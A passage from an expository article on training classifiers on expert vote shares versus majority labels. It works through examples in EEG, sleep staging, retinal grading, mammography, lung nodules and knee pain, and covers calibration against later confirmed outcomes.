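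The network scored better on calibration than 80% to 100% of the experts, but the measure is lenient. It summarizes in a single number whether someone chooses a category more or less often than colleagues do. A reader who said "seizure" whenever most experts did, and never otherwise, would score almost perfectly without ever showing that the experts were split. The researchers also applied the measure to the network's final labels, not its probabilities. They had already tuned the rule for choosing those labels so that the network's agreement with the consensus resembled the experts' own. The result therefore does not show whether the network's probabilities match the votes.

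### Vote shares as a competition

In 2024, Harvard Medical School's Harmful Brain Activity Classification contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, required entrants to predict the experts' vote shares for the same six categories. The organizers scored the predictions by KL divergence. Albumentations' *HMS* page lists 2,767 teams and $50,000 in prizes.

The contest tracker CLIST lists the fourth-place team with a score of 0.28, so the top three teams scored 0.28 or lower. It lists the team in 1,359th place, about the middle of the field, at 0.47. On a case where three of five experts say yes, a model would score 0.28 if it gave yes a probability of 0.89, and 0.47 if it gave yes a probability of 0.94.

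Even a perfect model could not have scored zero, because each panel is a sample of the experts who might have voted. Suppose 60% of all qualified experts would call a segment a seizure and 40% would call it lateralized periodic discharges. A model that predicted exactly these proportions would have an average KL divergence of 0.21 from the votes of three experts, and 0.05 from the votes of ten. On segments with three votes, most of a score like 0.28 could therefore be sampling noise.

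Several leading teams treated segments differently according to how many votes they had:

- The third-placed team's description of its code, *Harvard Medical School - Harmful Brain Activity Classification 3rd place solution*, names validation based on data selection as a key ingredient. A reader's notes on the solution, *HMS 3rd Solution part3*, also list a lower weight for less trusted data.
- The eleventh-placed team noticed that the vote counts formed two distinct groups. Training only on segments with at least eight votes gave it a score of 0.32, good enough for fourth place at the time. It later trained for ten passes on all the data and then for ten more on the segments with at least eight votes.
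- The fifteenth-placed team, in *HMS Competition*, describes keeping the segments with the most votes from each recording and removing those that overlapped. It also multiplied the KL divergence by a weight that gave more influence to segments with more votes.

The likelihood of the vote counts multiplies each segment's loss by the number of voters, which justifies the fifteenth-placed team's weighting. It does not justify discarding segments with few votes, because three votes give a noisy but unbiased estimate of expert opinion, and the noise averages out over many similar segments.

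Discarding those segments, or leaving them out of the final passes, makes more sense if their voters also differed. In Jing and colleagues' project, some of the segments outside the ten-vote group had labels from raters without specialist training. If those raters read EEGs differently from specialists, more of their votes would give a more precise estimate of their own opinion, not the specialists'. Segments with many votes may be better because of the number of votes, who cast them, or both, and the teams' results can't separate these explanations.

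### A probability for every stage of sleep

Sleep laboratories record EEG, eye movements and muscle tone through the night. A technician then assigns each 30-second stretch, or epoch, to one of five stages: wakefulness, REM sleep, or one of three levels of non-REM sleep, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest). *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy* (Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier finding that technicians agree on about 83% of epochs, but only 63% for N1 and 67% for N3. They disagree partly because the stages divide a continuum. An epoch with 18% slow waves counts as N2, and one with 20% counts as N3.

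Their network gives a probability for each stage instead of a single answer. They plot these probabilities over the night in what they call a hypnodensity graph, which can show the probability of N3 rising gradually before N3 becomes the most likely stage.

The network trained on 2,784 recordings, each scored by only one technician, so it had no vote shares to learn from. It had to learn the spread of opinion from the different labels that technicians had given to similar epochs. This resembles sampling one vote per case and keeping it throughout training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that reusing the same sampled votes for many passes through their much smaller set of photographs made the network's predictions match the votes less closely. But a network trained on thousands of nights scored by many technicians is less likely to memorize individual labels.

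Stephansen and colleagues tested it on 70 recordings that six technicians had each scored. Their best combination of networks matched the six-person consensus on 87% of epochs. The individual technicians matched it on 74% to 85%, but the consensus included their own votes. When each technician was compared with only the other five, agreement was between 69% and 80%.

The researchers also weighted each epoch by the difference in votes between its two most popular stages, so a 3–3 tie had zero weight. The network's agreement with the consensus then rose to 94%, so many of its apparent errors were on epochs where the technicians also disagreed.

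The most useful result concerned narcolepsy, a disorder in which features of REM sleep intrude into wakefulness. A hypnodensity graph of a patient's night often gives substantial probability to several stages at once. The researchers measured this by multiplying pairs of probabilities:

Φ = p(wake)·p(N2) + p(wake)·p(REM) + p(N2)·p(REM)

Φ is one third if the network gives the three stages equal probability and zero if it gives one stage all the probability. The most informative of the 38 features was how early in the night 5% of the total Φ had accumulated. A classifier using these features detected 91% of patients with type 1 narcolepsy in the test recordings and ruled it out in 96% of the others. In two groups of patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the corresponding figures were 93% and 91%.

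The researchers diagnosed narcolepsy from other evidence, such as sudden attacks of muscle weakness or a low level of a brain chemical in the spinal fluid. The network's uncertainty therefore contained information about the patients that a single stage per epoch would have discarded. But that uncertainty may not match how technicians would vote on these patients. In the two groups where the researchers compared them, the network agreed with the technician on about 69% of epochs from patients with narcolepsy and 77% from the others.

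A 2023 review, *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography*, found that six programs that produce hypnodensity graphs agreed with human scoring about equally well. Sleep in patients with narcolepsy remains difficult to score. In *Improving automatic sleep stage scoring for narcolepsy through fine‐tuning* (2026), Thrainsson, Zhang and colleagues trained an existing network further on patients with disorders of excessive sleepiness. The network's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, rose from 0.72 to 0.75 on 23 test patients with narcolepsy or borderline narcolepsy. They did not vary the training target.

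### Soft consensus and majority labels

*Multi-Scored Sleep Databases* (Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues, 2022) trained the same networks with and without the scorers' vote shares, a comparison that Stephansen and colleagues had not made. It used three databases. IS-RC contains 70 recordings with six scorers each. DOD-H, with 25 healthy volunteers, and DOD-O, with 55 patients with sleep apnea, have five scorers per recording and come from *Dreem Open Datasets* (2019). *Dreem Open Datasets* took the majority's stage for each epoch and settled ties by following the scorer who agreed most with the others on that recording.

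The new target mixed the majority label with the vote shares. If three scorers say wake, one says N1 and one says N2, the shares are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and mixing them equally with the majority label gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The researchers tried ten mixtures, including the pure vote shares, and report the best for each network and database. They also tested ordinary label smoothing. One network, DeepSleepNet-Lite, uses a single EEG channel, while SimpleSleepNet uses all available channels and processes 21 epochs at a time.

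| Network and database | Accuracy, majority → soft | ECE, majority → soft | Similarity to the votes, majority → smoothing → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSleepNet-Lite, IS-RC | 69.6% → 75.8% | 0.096 → 0.190 | 0.772 → 0.806 → 0.836 |
| DeepSleepNet-Lite, DOD-H | 76.9% → 80.2% | 0.163 → 0.016 | 0.817 → 0.829 → 0.873 |
| DeepSleepNet-Lite, DOD-O | 77.3% → 79.4% | 0.131 → 0.009 | 0.840 → 0.859 → 0.878 |
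| SimpleSleepNet, IS-RC | 81.8% → 83.1% | 0.174 → 0.162 | 0.806 → 0.811 → 0.817 |
| SimpleSleepNet, DOD-H | 87.1% → 88.8% | 0.126 → 0.108 | 0.890 → 0.899 → 0.907 |
| SimpleSleepNet, DOD-O | 85.3% → 86.8% | 0.145 → 0.125 | 0.889 → 0.893 → 0.906 |

Accuracy against the majority rose in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 6.2 points. The similarity column gives the cosine of the angle between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares, which is 1 for a perfect match. Similarity also rose in every comparison, and by more than with label smoothing. But cosine similarity penalizes overconfidence only lightly. A network that gives the majority's stage a probability of 1 scores 0.83 on a 3–2 vote and 0.97 on a 4–1 vote, so much of the improvement in similarity may come from choosing the majority's stage more often.

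Calibration to the majority improved in five cases and worsened in one. On IS-RC, DeepSleepNet-Lite went from 79% confidence and 70% accuracy to 57% confidence and 76% accuracy, so it changed from overconfident by 9 percentage points to underconfident by 19. Kohli found the same kind of reversal with sentence pairs.

IS-RC may also have a problem with its votes. Fiorillo and colleagues found that two of its six scorers matched the consensus on only about 40% of epochs, barely better than chance. Stephansen and colleagues also used six scorers for the same 70 recordings, possibly not all the same people, and all six reached at least 74%. A trained scorer is unlikely to disagree as often as those two did, so a fault in the data is more likely, such as two sets of labels that are out of step with the recording. Majority voting would remove most such errors, but soft labels would train the network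 to reproduce them as if they were expert opinion. The largest gain in similarity came from this database, which has the least trustworthy votes.

SimpleSleepNet's results are also puzzling because its average confidence stayed above 99% whatever the target. Fiorillo and colleagues say it overfits to the majority vote, but on DOD-O its best target was the pure vote shares. A network that memorized those shares would reproduce the experts' splits. The cause is more likely something in the training or in how the researchers calculated confidence, so these three rows are weak evidence about soft labels.

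### Choosing cases for a second opinion

A predicted vote is useful if it shows which cases need another expert. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, studied this with retinal photographs of diabetic patients. They measured disagreement as the chance that two randomly chosen grades differ:

U = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

One way to predict this chance is to train a classifier on the vote shares and apply the formula to its output. The other is to train a model directly on the disagreement.

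The two routes can give different answers because doctors may know things that the photograph does not show. Suppose half the patients with a certain kind of photograph have a medical history that makes every doctor say yes, and the other half have one that makes every doctor say no. The doctors never disagree about a patient. But a classifier that sees only the photograph should predict yes with probability 0.5, and the formula turns this into a disagreement of 0.5, the highest possible with two answers. A model trained on disagreement would learn to predict zero. Raghu and colleagues prove that whenever the photograph leaves out relevant information in this way, the classifier route overestimates disagreement on average.

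The direct model distinguished high-disagreement photographs from the rest with an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. On a separate set with adjudicated grades, it also did better at finding photographs on which the majority of individual doctors differed from the adjudicated grade (81.0% against 79.0%). The researchers also ranked these photographs by how far the individual grades lay from the adjudicated one. The direct model's ranking was about as good as one based on the grades of five doctors per photograph, and the classifier's was about as good as one based on four. The gap is modest, but either method could help a clinic decide how to allocate its specialists' time.

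Predictions can also speed up the review of long recordings. Jing and colleagues used SPaRCNet's probabilities to group similar parts of 15 EEGs, each about 12 hours long, and one expert checked the label of each group. This took an average of just over two minutes per recording. *Rewiring the brain*, a 2026 review of AI in epilepsy, describes this kind of supervised assistance as the strongest case for using AI in the clinic soon.

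None of these methods can determine which expert is right. If a network predicts that 60% of experts will call a segment a seizure, the other 40% may still be correct. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* points out that SPaRCNet's majority labels may not match what electrodes implanted in the brain would record. If experts differ mainly in their thresholds, the doctor also has to choose a threshold that suits the patient, based on the harm of missing a seizure and the harm of unnecessary treatment.

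Raghu and colleagues illustrate the limitation with two retinal photographs. Every doctor graded the first as free of diabetic retinopathy, but grades for the second varied widely. An accurate prediction of the votes would have flagged the second for discussion. When specialists discussed the photographs, they decided that neither eye had the disease.

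## Vote shares and the chance of being right, where the truth arrives later

If four of five experts call a scan abnormal, the soft label is 0.8, the share of experts who chose that label. The chance that the scan really is abnormal also depends on how often each expert is right and whether experts tend to make the same mistakes, and the votes alone are not enough to determine either.

### What a split is worth

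Take five experts who err independently and are each right with probability 0.7, and a question with two answers that are equally likely beforehand. Suppose k of the five choose the leading answer. If that answer is right, k experts were right and 5 − k were wrong. If it is wrong, the numbers swap. Bayes' rule compares the two possibilities:

P(right | k votes) = 0.7ᵏ·0.3⁵⁻ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ·0.3⁵⁻ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ·0.7⁵⁻ᵏ)

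- For 3–2, this is 0.03087 / (0.03087 + 0.01323) = 0.70.
- For 4–1, it is 0.07203 / (0.07203 + 0.00567) = 0.93.
- For 5–0, it is 0.16807 / (0.16807 + 0.00243) = 0.99.

The vote shares are 60%, 80% and 100%, so they understate the first two chances and slightly overstate the third. A 3–2 vote is exactly as reliable as one expert's opinion. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Cournot explained why. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other cancel out, leaving a third as credible as if nobody else had testified (*English Translation of Cournot's "Exposition de la théorie des chances"*, 2019).

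Only the margin counts, then: the odds that the leading answer is right are 7/3 raised to the power of the margin. Three votes of five and sixty of a hundred both give a soft label of 0.6, but the five experts are wrong 30% of the time and the hundred about once in 23 million. (The softmax of raw vote counts, which some researchers use as a soft label, is this same formula for experts who are each right 73% of the time.)

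### One misleading case in ten

That calculation depends heavily on the experts being independent. In the artificial panel described earlier, one case in ten is misleading, and each expert is right on such a case with probability only 0.2. The table counts outcomes in 10,000 cases. For example, all five experts are wrong on 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 328 misleading cases.

| Vote | Ordinary, majority right | Ordinary, majority wrong | Misleading, majority right | Misleading, majority wrong | Majority right overall |
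|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 2,778 | 1,191 | 51 | 205 | 67% |
| 4–1 | 3,241 | 255 | 6 | 410 | 83% |
| 5–0 | 1,513 | 22 | 0 | 328 | 81% |

A unanimous panel is now slightly less reliable than a panel with one dissenter. Misleading cases are more likely than ordinary ones to produce unanimous votes, because 80% of experts choose the same wrong answer on misleading cases, while only 70% choose the right answer on ordinary ones. Misleading cases account for 328 of the 350 unanimous mistakes.

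Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyze the same effect in other settings. One is a laboratory test, with a 30% error rate, for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. But 1% of pots have contaminated clay that tests positive for Britain 90% of the time, regardless of origin. By their formula, confidence in a British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls to about 62% after twenty, because such a long run suggests contamination. They also apply the formula to police line-ups. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain.

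A contaminated pot gives the laboratory no information, so confidence falls back towards 50%. Misleading cases are worse because they point to the wrong answer. If seventeen experts from the artificial panel all agreed, they would be wrong more often than right.

Nobody can detect this from the votes alone. Suppose the tenth case is easy instead of misleading, with each expert right 80% of the time. Every split then occurs as often as before, but a unanimous panel is right 99% of the time instead of 81%. Methods that infer reliability from agreement cannot detect the difference either. In an example from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, a second witness's confirmation raises the probability that the first told the truth from 85% to 95%. The Dawid-Skene method raises its estimates of experts' reliability in much the same way when they agree, even if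 they agree because they share a mistake.

### What a model would learn to report

A model that reproduced its training target on every case would report the following confidence in the leading answer.

| Vote | Majority label | Soft label | Chance of being right, independent errors | Chance of being right, one misleading case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 100% | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| 4–1 | 100% | 80% | 93% | 83% |
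| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 81% |

Neither majority labels nor soft labels are calibrated to the truth, and which come closer depends on the experts. With the misleading cases included, the ECE against the correct answers is 0.24 for majority labels and 0.08 for soft labels. But if the experts err independently and are each right 90% of the time, the ECE is 0.01 for majority labels and 0.09 for soft labels. Majority labels do better here because they give 100% to the majority's answer, and a majority of five such experts is right 99% of the time.

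A new photograph comes without votes, so the model can only predict how a panel would tend to answer. Suppose it can recognize both the correct answer on ordinary photographs and the speck that makes a photograph misleading. Soft labels train it to give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on ordinary photographs and the wrong answer 0.8 on misleading ones. With majority labels from panels of five, these probabilities become 0.84 and 0.94. In both cases, the model is more confident on the misleading photographs, where it is wrong. Training on vote counts leads to the same predictions as soft labels, though the counts keep the panel size that the Bayes calculation needs.

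### Mammograms and the cancers that surface later

In breast screening, later evidence can show who was right without a vote. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and many of the cancers that readers missed come to light within a few years. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) trained and tested a Google system on such outcomes. They counted a mammogram as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months in the UK or 27 months in the US, whatever the original reader had concluded. Compared with those readers, the system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the US and 1.2 in the UK, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points. If the readers' verdicts had been the reference standard, the cases where the system was right and the reader was wrong would have counted as system errors.

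That test used stored images, whereas the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI support was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8%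 without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. In an earlier analysis, which ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes, screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers even if just as many surface later. The published rates imply about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If only the interval cancers had changed, sensitivity would have risen to about 76%, so roughly two thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. Some of those are cancers caught early, but others may never have caused harm, and a biopsy cannot show which are which.

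The trial also measured radiologists working with AI, and like the 2020 evaluation, it did not compare training targets. It shows that researchers can use an outcome to judge a screening system without relying on a panel's opinion of each image.

### Lung nodules: ratings against pathology

The comparison is more direct for lung nodules, because researchers have trained models on radiologists' ratings and tested them against pathology results. The ratings come from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which up to four chest radiologists rated each nodule from 1 (probably benign) to 5 (probably malignant). The radiologists had no clinical information and assumed every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker.

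In *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 330 other nodules that surgeons at Shanghai Chest Hospital had removed, half of them malignant. They trained a network on the LIDC ratings, counting averages of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and leaving out the 3s. The network was 82.2% accurate, with an AUC of 0.905, when tested against radiologists' ratings of other LIDC nodules. The table shows how well this network and several alternatives matched pathology.

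| Training target | Malignant nodules caught | Benign nodules recognized | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, yes or no, without the 3s | 89.1% | 31.5% | 60.3% | 0.707 |
| Ratings, yes or no, with the 3s as benign | 80.0% | 52.7% | 66.4% | 0.713 |
| Average rating as a number | 95.2% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 0.748 |
| Pathology only | 64.2% | 58.8% | 61.5% | 0.695 |
| Ratings without the 3s, then pathology | 73.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 0.748 |

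The rating-trained network classified only 31.5% of the benign nodules as benign. Further training on the confirmed nodules raised this to 60.0%, but the network also missed more cancers. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold for calling a nodule malignant, rose only from 0.707 to 0.748. Much of the correction therefore came from a shift in the threshold. Counting nodules rated 3 as benign gave almost the same accuracy without using pathology in training.

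A network trained on the average rating as a number, which is closer to a soft label, ranked the nodules as well as the network trained on pathology. It also had the 3s in its training data, so the choice of target may not fully explain the result. With only 330 nodules, the AUCs varied by three to seven points between test folds, as much as the differences in the table.

The ratings were still useful. Training on pathology alone gave an accuracy of 61.5%. Zhang and colleagues' method, which learns from pathology whether a nodule is malignant and from the radiologists how they would rate and outline it, reached 70.6%.

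These results probably make radiologists look worse than they are. Surgeons seldom remove a nodule that looks harmless, so the benign nodules in this test were the ones people were most likely to mistake for cancer. Across all nodules found in scans, the rating-trained network would surely classify more than 31.5% of the benign ones correctly.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction*, used pathology to correct the training labels instead. They had 180 biopsied nodules from the same hospital and trained a network to judge whether two nodules were of the same kind. For each LIDC nodule, they averaged the diagnoses of the most similar fifth of the biopsied nodules to get its new label. This relabeled more than half of the nodules rated 4 as benign. A network trained on the new labels was 67.2% accurate against pathology,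 compared with 60.6% when trained on the original ratings and 61.7% when trained on the biopsied nodules alone. The gain over the original ratings is about twelve more correct answers on 180 nodules.

LIDC has few confirmed labels. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) found only 77 cancers and 36 non-cancers in the dataset that met its standard of confirmation. Its system learned first from median ratings and then from confirmed cases. Researchers still use the ratings as a stand-in for cancer. *NodMAISI* (2025) aptly calls them "Radiologist Suspicion Labels". *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) still leaves out nodules rated 3, though it warns that doctors have to deal with uncertain nodules in practice.

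*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses radiologists' median ratings to teach the model to recognize visible features, such as spiky edges. Its malignancy labels come from screening programs, with 5,302 nodules for training and 2,487 from a different program for testing. This split is sensible because radiologists can judge whether an edge looks spiky, even if they can't see whether the nodule is cancer.

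### Knee pain

For knee X-rays, researchers have used the patient's own report of pain as the target. Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the scale doesn't measure.

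The data came from a US study of 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained a network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 of these people to predict the pain score the patient had reported for that knee, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from the others. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average, and the standard deviation of the scores was 16.2.

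| | Racial gap that remains | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.6 points | |
| Adjusting for the radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Adjusting for the network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap by income (32% against 16%) and by education (30% against 8%). It still explained more after the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the radiologists' grades, so it wasn't simply giving a finer version of the same grade. Its output also predicted pain within racial groups, so it wasn't just detecting a patient's race.

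The choice of training patients also affected the result. Networks trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much.

A larger panel of radiologists would not have helped here, because the error comes from the grading scale and not from the readers' eyesight. If the scale omits a kind of damage, every reader who follows it leaves that damage out of the grade, so a unanimous grade is no better than a split one.

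However, pain is a noisy target. The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not identify which features it was using. They estimated that using severe pain together with the network's measure of severity would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. Finding out whether those patients would benefit from surgery would require measuring a different outcome.

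### Recalibrating on a few confirmed cases

Most projects have many votes and few outcomes. They can train on the votes and then use the outcomes to convert the model's output into a chance of being right:

1. Train the model on the votes as usual and then freeze it.
2. Run it on a few hundred cases with confirmed outcomes that played no part in training.
3. Take its probability q for "yes" on each case and compute the log-odds s = log(q / (1 − q)).
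4. Choose the numbers a and b that make σ(a + b·s) predict the outcomes best, where σ is the logistic curve.

The slope b changes the model's confidence. For the five independent experts, b = 1.9 and a = 0 turn predicted shares of 60% and 80% into 68% and 93%, close to the correct 70% and 93%. The offset a moves the threshold, which the lung network needed. Temperature scaling adjusts only the slope, so it would have left every nodule on the same side of 50%.

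A correction with only two fitted numbers needs little data, but if its slope is positive, its curve always rises. In the artificial panel, the chance of being right instead dips from 83% on 4–1 votes to 81% on unanimous ones, so the best a rising correction can do is give both groups about 82%. There is a much bigger difference within the unanimous votes, which are right 99% of the time on ordinary cases and almost never on misleading ones. A correction based only on the model's confidence cannot separate these two kinds of case.

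To do so, it must also account for the speck, either through a third number in the formula or through further training of the network, as with the lung nodules. Either approach needs more confirmed cases, including enough with specks. Even measuring the 81% to within five percentage points takes about 240 unanimous cases. Fewer than one case in five is unanimous, so this requires about 1,300 confirmed cases in all. Confirmed cases could also be used to calibrate the sets of diagnoses that conformal prediction produces. The guarantee would then cover the true diagnosis instead of dermatologists' verdicts.

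There is little evidence that recalibrating a vote-trained model on outcomes works. The lung nodule experiments come closest to testing this, but they changed the whole network, did not report calibration error and had few cases.

Half of the nodules in their confirmed set were malignant, compared with 9% in LUNA25, one of the newer screening collections. A model calibrated to the surgical cases would therefore overstate the chance of malignancy in LUNA25. Correcting for the difference in frequency lowers a predicted chance of 50% to 9%, and one of 80% to 28%. Even this correction assumes that benign nodules look alike in the two groups, which is unlikely when surgeons chose the nodules in one group.

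### Outcomes that nobody looks for

Doctors biopsy what looks suspicious, so the experts' verdicts determine which cases get a confirmed outcome. Suppose radiologists all mistake a certain kind of scar for cancer and all overlook a certain kind of faint tumor. Biopsies of the scars reveal the first error. Nobody biopsies the tumors, and if the developers count unbiopsied cases as healthy, the confirmed set wrongly labels these tumor cases healthy. Recalibration then corrects the shared false alarms but not the shared misses.

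The usual remedy is to follow up everyone, as the Swedish count of interval cancers did. A more active one is to look for cancers where the readers saw none. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This approach finds cancers that the readers missed, but not those in women the AI also rated as low-risk.

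Checking a random sample of unsuspicious cases would cover both. If a clinic checks one in twenty, each checked case counts twenty times in the recalibration. The Thai eye-screening study did something similar when specialists reviewed 5% of the photographs on which the model and the graders agreed. Random checking is feasible when the check is a second look or a harmless scan, but no one can ethically biopsy healthy people at random.

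Follow-up takes time. The Swedish trial stopped enrolling women at the end of 2022 and published its interval cancers in January 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That trial will need longer still. By the time results arrive, a clinic may have new scanners and software, and the old correction may no longer fit. Shorter follow-up leaves mistakes in the labels. Zhang and colleagues note that the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study, counted patients as free of cancer after as little as one year, a short time for a slow-growing tumor.

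Some questions never get a confirmed answer. If a rash clears up before anyone learns what it was, doctors can only check a model's confidence against their colleagues' verdicts, or against an adjudicated label that may repeat their colleagues' errors. For matters of opinion, such as whether a message is polite, a model's confidence can only be calibrated to the votes.

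## When a model can beat the panel that taught it

A model can become better than the people who labeled its training data by avoiding their independent errors. It will still tend to learn the errors they share, because training rewards it for reproducing their verdicts.

In the artificial panel, where one case in ten is misleading, a single expert is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, and a majority of five is right 76% of the time. Suppose a model trained on unlimited data has learned the experts' average reaction to every case, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on ordinary cases and 0.2 on misleading ones. If it always reports its top answer, it is right 90% of the time, because it gets every ordinary case right and every misleading one wrong. If it draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, it is right 65% of the time, the same as a single expert.

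| Training target | Accuracy, top answer | Accuracy, sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels or vote counts | 90% | 65% |
| Majority labels from panels of five | 90% | 76% |

With two possible answers, all the targets lead to the same top answer, because an answer favored by more than half of all experts is also more likely than not to win a majority of any odd-sized panel. The ceiling here is 90% for a panel of any size, because most experts are wrong on the other 10% of cases. A majority vote of 101 experts gets close to that ceiling without any model.

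The choice of target can change a model's top answer when data are limited. Suppose a model has seen only three ordinary photographs of a certain kind, with five votes each. The majority of all fifteen votes is right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the majority of the three majority labels. A wrong noise model can reverse this advantage, as in the earlier example where a logistic curve fitted to soft labels predicted no at a point where 60% of labelers said yes.

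Unequal skill among the experts is another exception. Suppose the speck on the lens fools four doctors but never the fifth. The majority label is then wrong, and the soft label gives the right answer a probability of only 0.2. A model with a separate output for each doctor preserves the fifth doctor's answer, but there must still be some basis for preferring it. The learned weights in the eye-disease network of Guan and colleagues would favor the four wrong doctors because they agree with one another.

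### Digits with the wrong labels

Before building that network, Guan and colleagues tested the ceiling argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with known answers. They took 50,000 images, randomly changed some of the labels to one of the nine other digits, and trained a small network on the result. Each image kept the same label throughout training, so the network could not average out the errors by seeing several labels for it.

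| Wrong labels in training | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The network classified almost 92% of new digits correctly, even though four out of five of its training labels were wrong. The wrong labels were spread over the other nine digits, so a handwritten 7 had a 20% chance of being labeled 7 and only about a 9% chance of getting any other particular label. The correct label was therefore still the most common one among similar images.

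A model still learns much less from each noisy label than from a correct one. Guan and colleagues suggest comparing the two by how much information they carry about the truth. By that measure, one correct label is worth about 4.5 labels when half are wrong, and about 52 when 80% are wrong. The set of 50,000 labels with 80% wrong was therefore worth roughly 960 correct ones.

As the researchers point out, the result depends on the errors being random. If every wrong label had been the next digit up, the network would have learned the wrong answer for most images as soon as wrong labels outnumbered right ones. People's errors are somewhere between random and consistent, since a hastily written 7 is more likely to be mistaken for a 1 than for an 8.

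### Agreement between annotators

A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. At least 20 real systems had already done so when Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the opposite claim in research papers, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors.

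A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If two experts each independently choose the more popular of two answers with probability 0.7, they agree when both choose it or neither does, which is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer agrees with each of them 70% of the time, because only the expert's answer varies.

Richie and colleagues confirmed this with simulations. In the first, two annotators each labeled half of the 1,000 training cases according to the same logistic curve. On new cases, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 for one annotator against the other.

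They then varied how consistent the annotators were, how far apart their thresholds lay, how much they relied on a measurement that the model could not see, and whether the model sampled its answers. The model did better in 46 of 54 combinations. It was sampling its answers in seven of the eight exceptions. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent, had the same threshold and relied heavily on the hidden measurement, so they often agreed because of information the model lacked. The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

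These simulations measure agreement with annotators, not accuracy. In the artificial panel, two experts agree on 59% of cases, and the model that reports its top answer agrees with an expert on 71%. A model that was always right would agree with an expert on only 65%. The model that reports its top answer scores higher because it repeats the mistakes the experts share.

For the same reason, a high score against a panel does not guarantee a high score against the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy, but this bound fails when the model and the panel share enough mistakes. With five experts in the artificial panel, the bound holds, since the model matches their majority on 85% of cases and is right on 90%. With 101 experts, it fails, since the model matches the majority on practically every case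 but is still right on only 90%.

### Chess at low temperature

How a model's output is read matters most for language models and other systems that usually sample their answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when such a model can outperform every expert whose data it learned from. They prove that it cannot if every expert is equally likely to have labeled any given case and the model matches the experts' average behavior exactly and samples from it. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

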